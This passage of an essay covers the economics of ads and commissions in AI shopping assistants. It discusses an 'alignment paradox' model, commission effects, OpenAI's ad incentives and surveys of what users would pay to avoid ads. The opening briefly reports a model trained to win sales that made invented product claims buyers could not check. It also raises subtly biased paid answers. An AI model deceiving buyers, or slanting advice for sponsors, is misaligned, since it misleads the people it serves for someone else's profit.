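Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the original model's, in 56.2 per cent of 925 comparisons. But they only said which description would make them more likely to buy, so they never received a product that failed to match it. In Nelson's terms, the experiment measured first sales but not repeat sales. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalize invented claims. Their experiment is therefore most relevant to ads for things people buy once or can't judge afterwards.

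### A shopping assistant that ranks products correctly

Even an honest recommendation can lead to a worse purchase. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models an online shop that sells two of three competing products and earns a commission on each sale. Without AI, customers compare only the shop's two products. An AI assistant compares all three, including the one from another seller, and shows each customer the two that are best for her. In the model, the assistant has exact information about what she values and ranks the products correctly.

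Customers in the model still make mistakes when comparing products because they pay too much attention to whichever difference stands out. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can hurt them. Suppose a customer gives differences in quality only 70 per cent of their true weight. Her gain from each product is its value to her minus its price.

| Product | Worth to her | Price without AI | Gain without AI | Price with the assistant | Gain with the assistant |
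|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $60 | $40 | $58 | $42 |
| B | $88 | Not in the shop | – | $49 | $39 |
| C | $50 | $40 | $10 | $35 | $15 |

Without AI, she compares A and C. A is worth $50 more to her, which feels like $35, and costs only $20 more, so she buys A and gains $40. With AI, the assistant correctly shows her A and B. A is worth $12 more than B, but this feels like $8.40, which is less than the extra $9 A costs, so she buys B. She gains $39, which is $1 less than before, even though A is still the best product for her and has become cheaper.

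Guo and colleagues call this an "alignment paradox". The paradox harms only some customers, and customers as a whole can still gain from the assistant. An AI agent that chose for her would avoid the mistake by picking A. But sellers who know that an agent gives quality full weight may raise their prices, so letting an agent choose doesn't guarantee a better deal either.

The most profitable arrangement for the shop isn't reliably the best one for its customers. Among the AI designs in the model, the shop generally profits most by selling A and B and letting an agent choose. Compared with the shop's most profitable arrangement without AI, this can help both the shop and its customers, hurt both, or help one at the other's expense.

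Commissions can also affect how much an assistant asks about a customer's needs. Guo and colleagues describe work by Kumar and others (2026), in which a platform trying to maximize sales may ask few questions, while one that earns commissions may ask more. The extra questions produce better matches but also raise prices, which can cancel out the customer's gain.

These are theoretical results, and nobody has shown how often real shoppers lose this way. But the paradox can occur even with an honest assistant, so a rule against biased rankings wouldn't prevent it. A company could test for the problem by checking whether customers are happier with what they bought, not just whether the best product was on the list.

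### What restrains companies

OpenAI still has much more to lose from distrust than it earns from ads. EconoTimes reports that the company expects about $35 billion in revenue for 2026. If $3 billion of that came from ads, losing a little under a tenth of the other $32 billion would cancel the gain. The comparison is rough because the $3 billion reflects a holiday peak, but it suggests that OpenAI has a strong reason to avoid a scandal over paid answers. OpenAI has less reason to avoid a slight bias that users don't notice, and its reason to be careful will weaken if ads become a larger share of revenue.

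Users can also pay to avoid ads. OpenAI promises to always offer a paid plan without them, though ChatGPT's paid Go plan includes them. People on ChatGPT's free plan can turn ads off, but they then get fewer messages a day. In Jennifer Zou's survey of American users, 32 per cent of ChatGPT users had a paid plan, including plans from an employer or school, compared with 34 per cent of Claude users and 18 per cent of Gemini users.

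A rival can use the absence of ads as a selling point. In February 2026, Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials that mocked the idea of ads in AI assistants. AIChief reports that Altman called the company "dishonest" and said it sold an expensive product to rich people while OpenAI gave everyone free access. He has a point, because a paid plan without ads doesn't help someone who can't afford it. But if a free assistant's ads lead a user to spend an extra $10 a month on things she later wishes she hadn't bought, she loses more than an $8 subscription would cost.

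An assistant without ads can attract customers more easily than a credit card without hidden fees, because users can see what they are getting. It can win customers if avoiding ads is worth more to them than the revenue the company gives up. Zou estimated that value by asking people to choose between hypothetical plans that differed in price, sponsored content in answers, human review of conversations and the use of conversations to train the model. People would pay $6.46 a month to avoid sponsored answers, compared with $11.20 to avoid human review and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training.

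The $6.46 is about 26 times the 25 cents a month that ChatGPT's ads bring in per weekly user, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Zou surveyed Americans, while the 25 cents is a worldwide average, and American users are probably worth more to advertisers. People may also object more to sponsored content inside an answer than to a labeled ad below it. Zou's respondents didn't have to spend their own money. Price was the main reason for 38 per cent of their choices, and sponsored content for 16 per cent.

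When a task was sensitive, people were willing to pay more to avoid human review, but no more than usual to avoid sponsored answers. A company may therefore have no extra commercial reason to keep sponsorship out of sensitive conversations, even though biased advice could do more harm there than in a search for a recipe. OpenAI could help show what people actually give up to avoid ads by publishing how many free users accept fewer daily messages in exchange for turning ads off.
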